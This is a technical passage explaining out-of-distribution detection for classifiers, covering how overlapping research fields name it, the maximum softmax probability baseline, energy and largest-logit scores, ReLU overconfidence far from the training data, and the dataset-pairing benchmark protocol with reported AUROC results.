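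The same paper can also be classified under different names. The 2018 paper on outlier exposure by Hendrycks and colleagues has both "anomaly" and "outlier" in its title. Vaze and Han cited it under anomaly detection in their open-set work. Three years later, with Wang, they listed its method in a table as developed for OOD detection. Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks, also list it under OOD detection. The method suits all of these tasks, so none of these labels is really wrong, but a literature search on any single name will miss relevant work.

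Similar methods have counted as new in separate fields under different names. Salehi and colleagues point out that training with outliers from other datasets is called "outlier exposure" in one place and "background modeling" in another, and that it closely resembles what a third group calls semi-supervised anomaly detection.

### Why people swap the names, and when they shouldn't

Ruff and colleagues give a good reason for ignoring the distinctions: the methods are essentially the same. Their formal definition explains why. Let $p^+$ be the density of the normal data. The set of anomalies is then

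$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

the inputs that the normal distribution rarely produces. Dogs, LaPerms and new breeds all belong to this set. What separates them is where they came from, and a detector that sees only $x$ has no access to that. It can compute a score and compare it with a threshold, whichever name its designer prefers.

According to Yang and colleagues, researchers in all five areas also evaluate methods with AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, and with other measures computed from the same scores. Open-set researchers, like OOD researchers, use the top softmax probability as their standard baseline. Researchers can therefore apply a method from one field in another without changing its code.

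The distinctions start to matter when a method relies on something that only one of the tasks provides. Clean training data are an example. Hojjati and colleagues write the data of a contaminated collection as a mixture,

$$p(x) = (1 - \eta)\, p^+(x) + \eta\, p^-(x),$$

where $p^-$ is the density of the anomalies and $\eta$ their share. Suppose someone collects 4s but 1% of the images are 9s. Take the density of a typical 9 under $p^-$ as 1, and suppose that an oddly written but genuine 4 has a density of 0.002 under $p^+$. In the mixture, the 9 gets about 0.01 and the odd 4 about 0.002. A detector that learned this mixture perfectly would flag the 4 before the 9. Someone who took a novelty detector designed for clean data and applied it to a raw collection could get this result without any warning. Salehi and colleagues describe anomaly methods that filter the training data as they learn,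 relying on the anomalies being rare.

Class labels are another such thing. With a single training class, softmax has only one term in its sum, so

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}} = 1$$

for every input. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel then gives a 4, a 7 and a photograph of a cat the same perfect score. Salehi and colleagues describe one-class classification as open-set recognition with the number of known classes set to one. On paper this is a small change, but it removes the comparison between classes on which the softmax score depends. They mention a one-class method that, after enough training, maps every input to the same point whether it is normal or not, because that is the easiest way to satisfy its training objective.

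A system that has to label familiar inputs must be judged on its labeling as well as its detection. An open-set digit reader that detected every unknown digit but confused 4s with 5s would be useless for sorting mail. Yang and colleagues therefore list measures that combine the two. One counts how many familiar inputs the system labels correctly at a fixed rate of false acceptances. Lang and colleagues include labeling in their definition. They add one class for all unfamiliar inputs to the $K$ familiar classes, and the goal is to minimize errors over all $K+1$ classes.

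The names also imply different uses for flagged inputs. Ruff and colleagues describe outliers as noise that analysts often remove, anomalies as the data points of interest, and novelties as a reason to update the model. If the digit reader flags a stack of handwritten letters, a researcher cleaning a training set would delete them, an inspector looking for forged forms would examine each one, and an engineer extending the reader would get them labeled and train a new version that also reads letters. Yang and colleagues use the term "open-world recognition" for the last case, in which a system finds new classes, labels them and keeps learning.

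Different mistakes matter in these uses. The researcher can wrongly delete a few odd 4s out of 60,000 images with little harm, unless they are the only examples of a particular handwriting. The engineer loses training material every time the detector mistakes a letter for a digit, because that letter is never collected. Both could use the same detector, but probably with different thresholds.

### Do open-set and OOD methods rank alike?

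If open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same problem, a method that does well on benchmarks for one should do well on benchmarks for the other. For a long time there was little evidence about whether this was true. Vaze and colleagues say that comparing methods across the two settings is difficult because the protocols differ, especially in whether a method may train on extra data. They mention two open-set methods that performed competitively on OOD benchmarks without extra data.

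Their experiments revealed a second obstacle, a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They had trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on every class. Pooling several datasets presumably explains some of the correlation, since an easy dataset raises both numbers. On ImageNet alone, a large collection of photographs, the correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

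So a detection method can look better just because it uses a better classifier, and much of the field's apparent progress had been progress in ordinary classification. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the published AUROC of the softmax baseline was 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues raised it to 82.7% with longer training and other standard improvements, without changing the detection score. The best earlier method in their comparison, a complicated one that estimates how densely the training data cover the network's internal features, had reached 79.3%. They then replaced the top probability with the largest logit, which raised the baseline to 83.0%.

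Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same kind of network throughout and applying scores from both fields to it. For OOD detection they trained on CIFAR-10 and used six other image collections as unfamiliar data. For open-set recognition they used four tests in which the network learns some classes and meets others later. They averaged each result over five runs. These are the AUROC values, in per cent, for ordinarily trained networks:

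| Score | Field it comes from | Average on OOD tests | Average on open-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized ODIN | OOD detection | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Energy | OOD detection | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Largest logit | open-set recognition | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| Top softmax probability | OOD detection | 93.4 | 88.9 |

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two settings. Ranking all eleven scores and combinations they tried on these networks in each setting gives a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. The same two scores rank last in both.

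The best method on the OOD tests can be a poor choice for open-set detection. Generalized ODIN, a version of the ODIN detector with its own training objective, led the OOD tests by almost three points but fell below the plain softmax baseline on the open-set tests. On networks trained with outlier exposure, GradNorm, a score based on gradients, was best on the OOD tests with 99.4% but reached only 88.7% on the open-set tests, where the top softmax probability scored 93.2%.

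The agreement between the energy score and the largest logit is less informative than it looks, even though one comes from each field. The energy score is, up to its sign, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and for $K$ classes

$$\max_k z_k \;\le\; \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} \;\le\; \max_k z_k + \log K.$$

With ten classes, the two scores differ by at most 2.3, and by almost nothing when one logit is much larger than the rest. Their nearly equal results therefore reflect the similarity of the formulas more than anything about the two tasks.

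The networks' internal activations may explain the reversals. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation at successive stages of a network. In the early stages, which respond to edges and textures, activations for withheld CIFAR-10 classes were much like those for familiar test images, and they differed only later. Some of the OOD datasets, such as SVHN's photographs of house numbers, differed from the early stages. A score that picks up changes in texture therefore has an advantage on the OOD tests but little to detect on the open-set tests. That may be what happened to Generalized ODIN, which Yang and colleagues cite as work that also tries to detect covariate shift.

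When Wang and colleagues moved to larger photographs and tested new classes separately from familiar classes with a changed appearance, the differences between scores mostly disappeared for new classes. The top softmax probability, the largest logit and the energy score averaged 80.68%, 80.74% and 80.65% on new classes, and 75.5%, 77.9% and 78.1% on familiar classes with a changed appearance.

The correlation may not carry over to newer kinds of model either. Wang and colleagues also tried CLIP, a network pre-trained on images paired with text. It fell on the trend line of the other methods when they kept it fixed and trained only a final layer on top, but not when they fine-tuned it or used it without further training.

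## The maximum softmax probability as a detection score

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the highest softmax probability, which later papers call the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. A classifier already computes this number when it predicts a label, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

To use it, someone trains a classifier in the ordinary way, without any out-of-distribution data. They then run each new input through the network, apply softmax to the logits and keep the largest probability. If $m$ is the predicted class, the score is

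$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}.$$

A threshold on the score determines which inputs to flag. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not pick one because their metrics cover all thresholds. In practice, people usually choose a threshold that results in accepting a high share of held-out in-distribution data.

Suppose a classifier with three classes returns the logits (5, 2, 1) for one input. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the MSP is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. For a second input, it returns (2, 1.5, 1). The exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, so the MSP is 0.51. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the first input and flags the second as out-of-distribution.

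A third input with the logits (10, 7, 6) also gets 0.94. Each logit is 5 higher than in (5, 2, 1), but the score depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, which is 3 and 4 in both cases.

Some models need an adjustment before softmax is applied. The speech network of Hendrycks and Gimpel labels every instant of a recording, and at most instants it predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence. Including the blank's logit made clean and noisy recordings harder to tell apart, so they removed it.

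### A poor measure of confidence and a useful ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel say that the softmax probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence". A classifier with no idea what it is looking at should presumably spread its probability evenly. Theirs did nothing of the kind:

| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Mean MSP | MSP if all classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text (45 parts of speech) | words from weblogs | 93% | 2% |
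| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | 92% | 10% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN, a collection of scenes | 56% | 1% |

The weblog figure is less alarming than the others because most words in a blog have a correct part of speech, so high confidence is often justified, whereas noise has no correct digit label. The 56% for scenes is still high, since an even spread over a hundred classes would give each class 1%.

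These averages also depend heavily on the network. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a mean of 98% for Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They later trained a wider network for longer, and the mean fell to 77%. The later version still describes the averages for images as "above 75%", although its table includes 56%, 63%, 72% and 74%. That wording seems to be left over from the first version, where only one average was below 75%.

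A detector can work even if unfamiliar inputs get high scores on average, because it only needs familiar inputs to score higher. The digit classifier gave uniform noise a mean MSP of 0.83, which is low for a digit, and a random digit scored higher than a random noise image about 99% of the time. Because only the order of the scores matters, replacing every score by its square or its logarithm doesn't affect detection, as long as the threshold is changed in the same way.

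### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of ReLU networks will classify almost any input with nearly 100% confidence if the input is multiplied by a large enough number. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

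A ReLU network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually enters a region where it stays forever. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

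$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The lead of the top class over any other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, the exponentials in the denominator of the MSP shrink to zero, and the MSP approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the region, which is hardly a restriction for a normally trained network.

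The logits (2, 1.5, 1) illustrate this if one ignores the constants. Doubling them gives (4, 3, 2) and an MSP of 0.67, and multiplying them by ten gives (20, 15, 10) and an MSP of 0.99. The input has become larger but no more typical of its class. If the logits are divided by a fixed number, which is part of the ODIN detector, $\alpha$ must be larger to reach the same MSP.

The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from the training examples. An input far from all of those examples therefore gets nearly equal logits and nearly equal probabilities.

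Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. They took images of uniform noise, scaled each one until the network was 99.9% confident, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN's house numbers. After clipping, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%, depending on the training data. However, a factor of 28 leaves about 96% of the pixel values at their maximum, so these images are nearly blank white with a few specks.

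The theorem doesn't strictly cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier either, because it used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. The two functions are almost identical for inputs of large magnitude, so the classifier probably behaves similarly far from the data.

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a digit network to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise they had altered to make the network as confident as possible. The median scaling factor rose from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, but the mean confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82% to 75%. Overconfidence on extreme inputs and overconfidence on handwritten letters appear to be different problems, so fixing one may do little for the other.

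### Why the ranking works at all

It is surprising that the MSP detects anything, given that softmax networks can be so confident about noise. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that the scaling argument is misleading for images. In a diagram with two inputs, the obvious way to make a point unfamiliar is to move it outwards. But a photograph of a shoe differs from a handwritten 4 in how its pixel values are arranged, not in their range.

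Their explanation starts with the last layer before the logits. Training turns a network into a filter for the features that distinguish its classes, such as the strokes and loops of digits. An unrelated image rarely contains those features, so the activations in this layer tend to be weaker, or to occur in combinations that the training data did not produce. Leaving out the constants, the logit of class $k$ is

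$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w_k$ the class's weights and $\theta_k$ the angle between them. Weaker activations shrink all the logits together. If $\lVert h \rVert$ falls by half, (5, 2, 1) becomes (2.5, 1, 0.5) and the MSP drops from 0.94 to 0.74. An unusual combination widens the angle to the nearest class, which also lowers the MSP when the classes' weights point in evenly spread directions. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks come fairly close to such an arrangement.

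To test the filter idea, they shrank the MNIST images to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and trained a network on them. They then drew more than 100 million random patterns and looked at the ones that made the network most confident. These patterns were noisy, but all contained features that resembled digits.

Pearce and colleagues limit their claim to unrelated datasets that nobody has chosen to fool the network. The claim fails badly without that limit. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to raise the confidence of an ordinary digit classifier, a random digit received higher confidence than the altered noise only 3% of the time. An MSP detector may therefore be reasonably good at catching inputs that are out of distribution by accident, but very bad at catching inputs designed to fool it.

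Pearce and colleagues also tried to measure how much different causes contribute to the score's failures. They trained networks on five datasets, tested each network using the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs, and compared softmax scores with an estimate of how densely the training data cover the last layer. The density estimate raised the average AUROC from 88.4% to 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point gain to a shortcoming of softmax, which gives high confidence to some unfamiliar inputs far from the training data and legitimately low confidence to ambiguous training examples. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of 100% to unfamiliar inputs that no score computed from the last layer alone could separate, because their activations coincide with those of familiar inputs, like the dogs among the cats in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues.

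The split between softmax and overlap assumes that the density estimate is accurate, since any error in the estimate counts as overlap. The split also varies a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-100, softmax accounted for 2.0 points and overlap for 17.5. On MNIST, softmax accounted for 3.2 points and overlap for 0.5, so a better score would help a digit classifier more than the averages suggest.

### Divergence from equal probabilities

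The MSP does not depend on how the rest of the probability is distributed. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives its top class 50%. The MSP is 0.5 whether the other 50% goes to a single class, which suggests two plausible labels, or is spread over all 99 others, which suggests no strong second candidate.

In the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a score that takes the whole distribution into account. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax probabilities and the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class $1/K$:

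$$D(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Since $\log K$ is constant, ranking inputs from highest to lowest divergence is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy. The divergence is 3.9 for the choice between two labels and 1.6 for the even spread.

On a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with Gaussian noise, the divergence reached an AUROC of 93%, against 84% for the MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as an example of how other statistics could "occasionally outperform" the baseline. In a footnote in the same version, they describe the results of the two scores as "highly correlated". The later version keeps the footnote but drops the example.

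Both statements can be true, because a correlation across many tests can have exceptions. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is usually small. Entropy beat the MSP by 0.7 points of AUROC on average, with the biggest gain, 2.0 points, on CIFAR-100 and no gain on MNIST. That makes sense, since with more classes there are more ways to distribute the remaining probability. With only two classes, the MSP determines the other probability, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

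### The abnormality module

The abnormality module of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses more than the softmax output. They built it in stages:

1. They attached a decoder to an ordinary classifier. The decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal activations. They trained both parts together on in-distribution examples.
2. They froze these layers, so later training could not change the classifier or the decoder.
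3. They added new layers that judge the quality of the reconstruction, using the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.
4. They trained only the new layers, on clean training examples and on distorted copies. The final output is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how normal the input is, and it serves as the detection score.

The method reconstructs the input because a decoder trained only on digits should reconstruct other inputs less accurately. The distorted copies give the new layers examples of poor reconstructions.

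The speech classifier had to identify the sound at the centre of a short stretch of audio. Hendrycks and Gimpel distorted the training examples with artificial noise, such as white noise, and tested the module on recordings with real background noise from airports, restaurants and trains, and on Chinese speech. The average AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the module. One of the largest gains was for restaurant noise, from 68% to 95%. For MNIST, the average rose from 93% to 100% after rounding.

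The gain on speech also suggests that the MSP detects the classifier's confusion rather than the change in the input. The abnormality module responds to the change itself. Background noise barely reduced this network's accuracy, and the MSP hardly reacted to the restaurant noise. An earlier network of theirs made far more mistakes on noisy speech, and its MSP detected restaurant noise with an AUROC of 98%.

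One of the MNIST results is easy to discount because Gaussian noise was used in both training and testing. The perfect score on notMNIST is more impressive, as the module had not seen any typeface characters. But the method takes more work than the MSP because it requires a decoder, a second round of training and a guess about which distortions adequately represent the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

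### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Two later scores use the logits directly, without the division that makes softmax probabilities sum to one. One is the largest logit, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may recognize a dog but be unable to tell which of two breeds it is. The two breeds then share the probability, the MSP falls to about one half, and the detector flags a familiar animal as out-of-distribution.

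The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The formula is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

In physics-inspired terms this is the negative of the "free energy", so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high score. A fourth set of logits, (10, 10, 1), can stand for the dog of uncertain breed:

| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy score |
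|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.94 | 5 | 5.07 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | 2 | 2.68 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.94 | 10 | 10.07 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |

The MSP ranks the dog last, just below the weak and undecided (2, 1.5, 1). The other two scores put it near or at the top, and they also separate (5, 2, 1) from (10, 7, 6). Liu and colleagues derived how the three are related:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

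Both terms on the right tend to be higher for in-distribution inputs. The MSP depends on the difference between them, so much of what they have in common cancels out. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The example slightly overstates the energy score's advantage. Over the whole SVHN test, the energy score had a lower AUROC than the MSP (91.0% against 91.9%). Its AUROC was also lower on images of textures (85.2% against 88.5%), and its average across all six test collections was only one point higher (91.9% against 90.9%). The improvement was much larger at the threshold where the detector accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, it also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images with the MSP, but 33% with the energy score.

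Liu and colleagues say that the energy score is "theoretically aligned" with the density of the training data. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class, and so raises the energy score of training examples. But the usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit of an input leaves the objective unchanged and raises the energy score by 5. Training therefore doesn't determine the size of the logits, and a network could in principle give large ones to unfamiliar inputs without doing worse on the objective. In practice, familiar inputs usually get larger logits, probably because of the weaker activations that Pearce and colleagues describe.

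The largest logit has a similar record. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no gain on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC rose from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. For photographs of other kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%. They report a gain from 85.2% to 87.2% for ImageNet, but the individual results in their table average 84.6% and 85.2%, so the gain may be smaller than reported.

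The largest logit has a clearer advantage when a photograph can have several labels. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a picture of a dog beside a car gets a low MSP even if the classifier recognizes both. Applying softmax lowered the AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, whose photographs can have several labels.

Keeping the size of the logits makes a score worse at detecting misclassifications. The dog of uncertain breed is in-distribution, but the classifier has about an even chance of naming the wrong breed. The MSP flags it, and the other two scores do not. This may be part of the trade-off described in *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, in which many detectors that beat the MSP on out-of-distribution inputs are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

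Using the absolute size of the logits does not always improve detection. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report that for CLIP the softmax score generally separates inputs better than the largest logit, which ignores all the other classes. They criticize softmax for discarding the logits' absolute size and propose the average lead of the top logit over the rest. That score is 3.5 for both (5, 2, 1) and (10, 7, 6), so it also discards absolute size. It still corrects the MSP's ranking of the dog of uncertain breed and the undecided (2, 1.5, 1), giving the dog 4.5 and the other only 0.75.

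## Testing with one dataset as in-distribution and others as out-of-distribution

To measure how well a score such as the MSP detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers need inputs they already know to be in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained these by combining datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, used that dataset's test examples as the in-distribution inputs, and took the out-of-distribution inputs from other sources. They list this choice of standard tasks and metrics as a separate contribution from the baseline score.

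### The protocol step by step

Their code for the digit classifier is public. It includes *MNIST Softmax Stats*, a notebook that shows each piece of code together with its output. The notebook has enough detail for someone to repeat the test, for example with the typeface characters of notMNIST as the unfamiliar inputs:

1. Train a classifier on the 60,000 MNIST training digits in the ordinary way. No letters take part in the training, and the MSP has no settings to adjust on them.
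2. Run the 10,000 test digits through the network and record the MSP of each one.
3. Take images from another source. The notebook uses 10,000 letters from notMNIST.
4. Convert those images to the format of the training images if necessary.
5. Run them through the same network and record the MSP of each one.
6. Mark every score with its source, 1 for a digit and 0 for a letter, and compute the metrics from the marks and the scores.
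7. Report each metric beside the value that a detector with random scores would get.

The result does not depend on which labels the network gives the letters, such as whether it reads an A as a 4 or a 9.

MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels and show light strokes on a dark background. For the conversion in step 4, the notebook removes the colour from CIFAR-10 photographs and shrinks them to that size. For Omniglot's handwritten characters, it also swaps light and dark. Without the swap, the characters would differ from the digits in background as well as shape, and a detector might succeed by reacting to the background alone.

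Step 7 matters more for some metrics than for others. A random detector always has an AUROC of 50%, but its AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) equals the share of positive examples in the mixture. When Hendrycks and Gimpel first tested CIFAR-100 against scenes from SUN, the AUPR was 66% with the CIFAR-100 images as positives and 90% with the scenes as positives. A random detector would have scored 27% and 73% respectively, so the 66% is further above chance than the 90%.

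### Labels for free

The experimenter can label the images for this test without looking at them, because they know which dataset each one came from. Liang and colleagues write this label as the hidden variable $Z$. The experimenter can add another 10,000 labelled examples by downloading one more dataset. If the test instead used the inputs that a post office's digit reader actually receives, someone would have to sort them by hand.

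Each image is labeled in-distribution or out-of-distribution by the dataset it came from, even if an out-of-distribution image shows something from an in-distribution class. To reduce this overlap, *MNIST Softmax Stats* uses only 15 Omniglot alphabets, about 9,200 images, because the others have characters that look like digits. It doesn't filter notMNIST this way, although that dataset's letters, A to J, include I, which looks like a 1 in many typefaces. Overlap is harder to remove from photographs. CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains and the sea, and SUN has scenes of all three. The test counts it as a mistake when the detector accepts a forest from SUN, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

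### Four sources of unfamiliar data

Most of the pairs in the paper take their out-of-distribution examples from a second, existing dataset. Besides the image collections, Hendrycks and Gimpel pair film reviews from IMDB with reviews of other products, newspaper text with tweets and blogs, and English speech with Chinese speech. The two datasets in a pair usually differ in several ways at once, including their classes, style and collection method.

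Hendrycks and Gimpel also split single text datasets by class. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as out-of-distribution data. They did the same with two collections of Reuters news stories, withholding 2 of 8 subjects in one and 12 of 52 in the other. Open-set researchers build their benchmarks this way. Splitting a single collection removes most differences of style between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts.

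**Distorted inputs.** Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed recordings from TIMIT, a collection of English speech, with real background noise. The speech stayed at full volume and the noise was at 30%, but the network's transcripts contained more than twice as many errors. The noisy recordings have the same speakers and sentences as the clean ones and differ only in the noise, so this pair isolates a single change better than any other in the paper.

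**Synthetic noise.** The last source is a random-number generator, which fills each image with Gaussian or uniform noise. The experimenter still has to choose how strong the noise is. In *MNIST Softmax Stats* the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1. According to a comment in the code, detection will fail at 100 because the input then has too much energy, but that case is unrealistic. One would expect this failure from Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs.

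These are the main results for the MSP in the published paper:

| Source of OOD data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other dataset | CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95 |
| Other dataset | CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN scenes | 91 |
| Other dataset | MNIST digits | notMNIST letters | 85 |
| Other dataset | IMDB film reviews | Customer Reviews (products) | 95 |
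| Other dataset | newspaper text | weblogs | 61 |
| Other dataset | TIMIT, English speech | Chinese speech | 85 |
| Held-out classes | 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 |
| Held-out classes | 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | 92 |
| Held-out classes | 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | 95 |
| Distorted inputs | TIMIT | TIMIT with eight kinds of background noise | 98 to 100 |
| Synthetic noise | CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian noise | 97 |

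In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel give a scale for interpreting AUROC values and call it debatable and imprecise. On this scale, 90% and above is excellent, 70% to 80% is fair, and 60% to 70% is poor.

The published version also pools all the unfamiliar speech into one test, with an AUROC of 97%. Since the in-distribution recordings are the same throughout, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate ones, weighted by the number of examples. The 85% for Chinese therefore has little effect when averaged with eight results of 98% or more. Someone who read only the pooled figure would not learn that the detector has trouble with a foreign language.

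### Why some pairs are hard

The lowest value, 61% for weblogs, is due more to the overlap between blog and newspaper words described earlier than to a failure of the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel mark the weblogs in their table as "atypically close to the training distribution".

The newsgroups are a fairer test, because the withheld subjects really are new classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't list the five they withheld, but the full collection includes closely related subjects, such as separate groups for IBM and Macintosh hardware. A classifier that knows only one of these could easily mistake a post from the other for one it knows. On average, the classifier was more confident about posts from the withheld subjects, with an MSP of 65%, than about posts from familiar subjects that it misclassified, with an MSP of 53%. It was also a very simple linear classifier, which represented each word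 as a short list of numbers and averaged the lists, and a better one might have done better on the same split.

notMNIST was probably harder to detect because printed letters are made of the same strokes and loops as digits. Omniglot's characters also have strokes, but their AUROC was much higher, at 96%. Part of that difference may come from the choice of alphabets, since the notebook removed lookalikes from Omniglot but not from notMNIST.

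The MSP detected English speech with faint restaurant noise almost perfectly but did worse on Chinese speech, even though a listener would notice the Chinese at once and might hardly care about the noise. The network classifies individual speech sounds, and many Mandarin sounds resemble English ones, so it can presumably classify some of them with confidence, while noise blurs nearly every sound. This fits the earlier observation that the MSP reflects the classifier's uncertainty more than the change in the input.

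### The classifier's own mistakes

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested misclassification detection, which needs no second dataset. They divided the in-distribution test set into examples the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, then measured how well the MSP separates the two groups. This test needs no extra labelling either, because the test set already includes the correct answers. They left out speech because a transcript can be wrong to different degrees, so transcripts don't divide cleanly into right and wrong.

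| Classifier | AUROC for its own mistakes (%) | AUROC for an OOD source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97 | 85 (notMNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 95 (SUN) |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 91 (SUN) |
| IMDB film reviews | 82 | 95 (product reviews) |
| 15 newsgroups | 89 | 75 (5 other newsgroups) |
| Newspaper text | 96 | 61 (weblogs) |

Neither error detection nor out-of-distribution detection is reliably easier. The film-review classifier has the worst error detection of the six but ties for the best out-of-distribution detection, and the newspaper classifier is nearly the reverse. A good result on one task is therefore little evidence of a good result on the other, even though both use the same classifier and score.

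With an error rate of 1.69%, the classifier mislabels only 169 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, so a few unusual mistakes could noticeably shift the MNIST figure.

### Which test examples count as in-distribution

Hendrycks and Gimpel contradict themselves about which in-distribution test examples they used, which is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce their out-of-distribution results. In one passage they say that they treat "the in-distribution, correctly classified test set examples as positive", but a page later they say that they use "all test set examples". Misclassified examples tend to have a low MSP, so leaving them out makes the in-distribution examples easier to distinguish from the out-of-distribution ones.

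The notebook settles the question for the digits. It computes every result both ways, and the numbers in the first version of the paper match the calculation that leaves out the misclassified digits:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, all test digits | AUROC, correctly labelled digits only | Printed in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 95.25 | 96.00 | 96 |
| notMNIST | 82.87 | 83.71 | 84 |
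| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 93.70 | 94.47 | 94 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.29 | 89.12 | 89 |
| Uniform noise | 97.89 | 98.63 | 99 |

A second notebook, *MNIST Abnormality Module*, contains the softmax results that Hendrycks and Gimpel compared with their abnormality module. The published values again match the calculation that uses only correctly labelled digits.

The base rates printed for the photographs also suggest that the test excluded images the classifier got wrong. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, so if all of them counted and the noise sets were the same size, both datasets would make up the same share of their mixtures. The first version gives 49% for CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise and 43% for CIFAR-100, which matches mixing 10,000 noise images with only the correctly classified test images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.77% of its test images, which leaves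 9,423, or 48.5% of the mixture. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified 25.1%, which leaves 7,490, or 42.8%.

The choice fits the paper's abstract, which compares correctly classified examples with both misclassified and out-of-distribution ones. But this situation doesn't arise in practice, because a deployed system can't identify its misclassified inputs and remove them before detection starts.

How much the choice matters depends on the classifier's error rate $e$. The AUROC for all test examples is a weighted average,

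$$A_{\text{all}} = (1 - e)\,A_{\text{correct}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares only the correctly classified examples with the unfamiliar ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ only the misclassified ones. For the digits, $e$ is so small that the AUROC changes by less than one point. The notMNIST row implies an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of about 27%, which means that a misread digit usually looked less familiar to the detector than a letter did.

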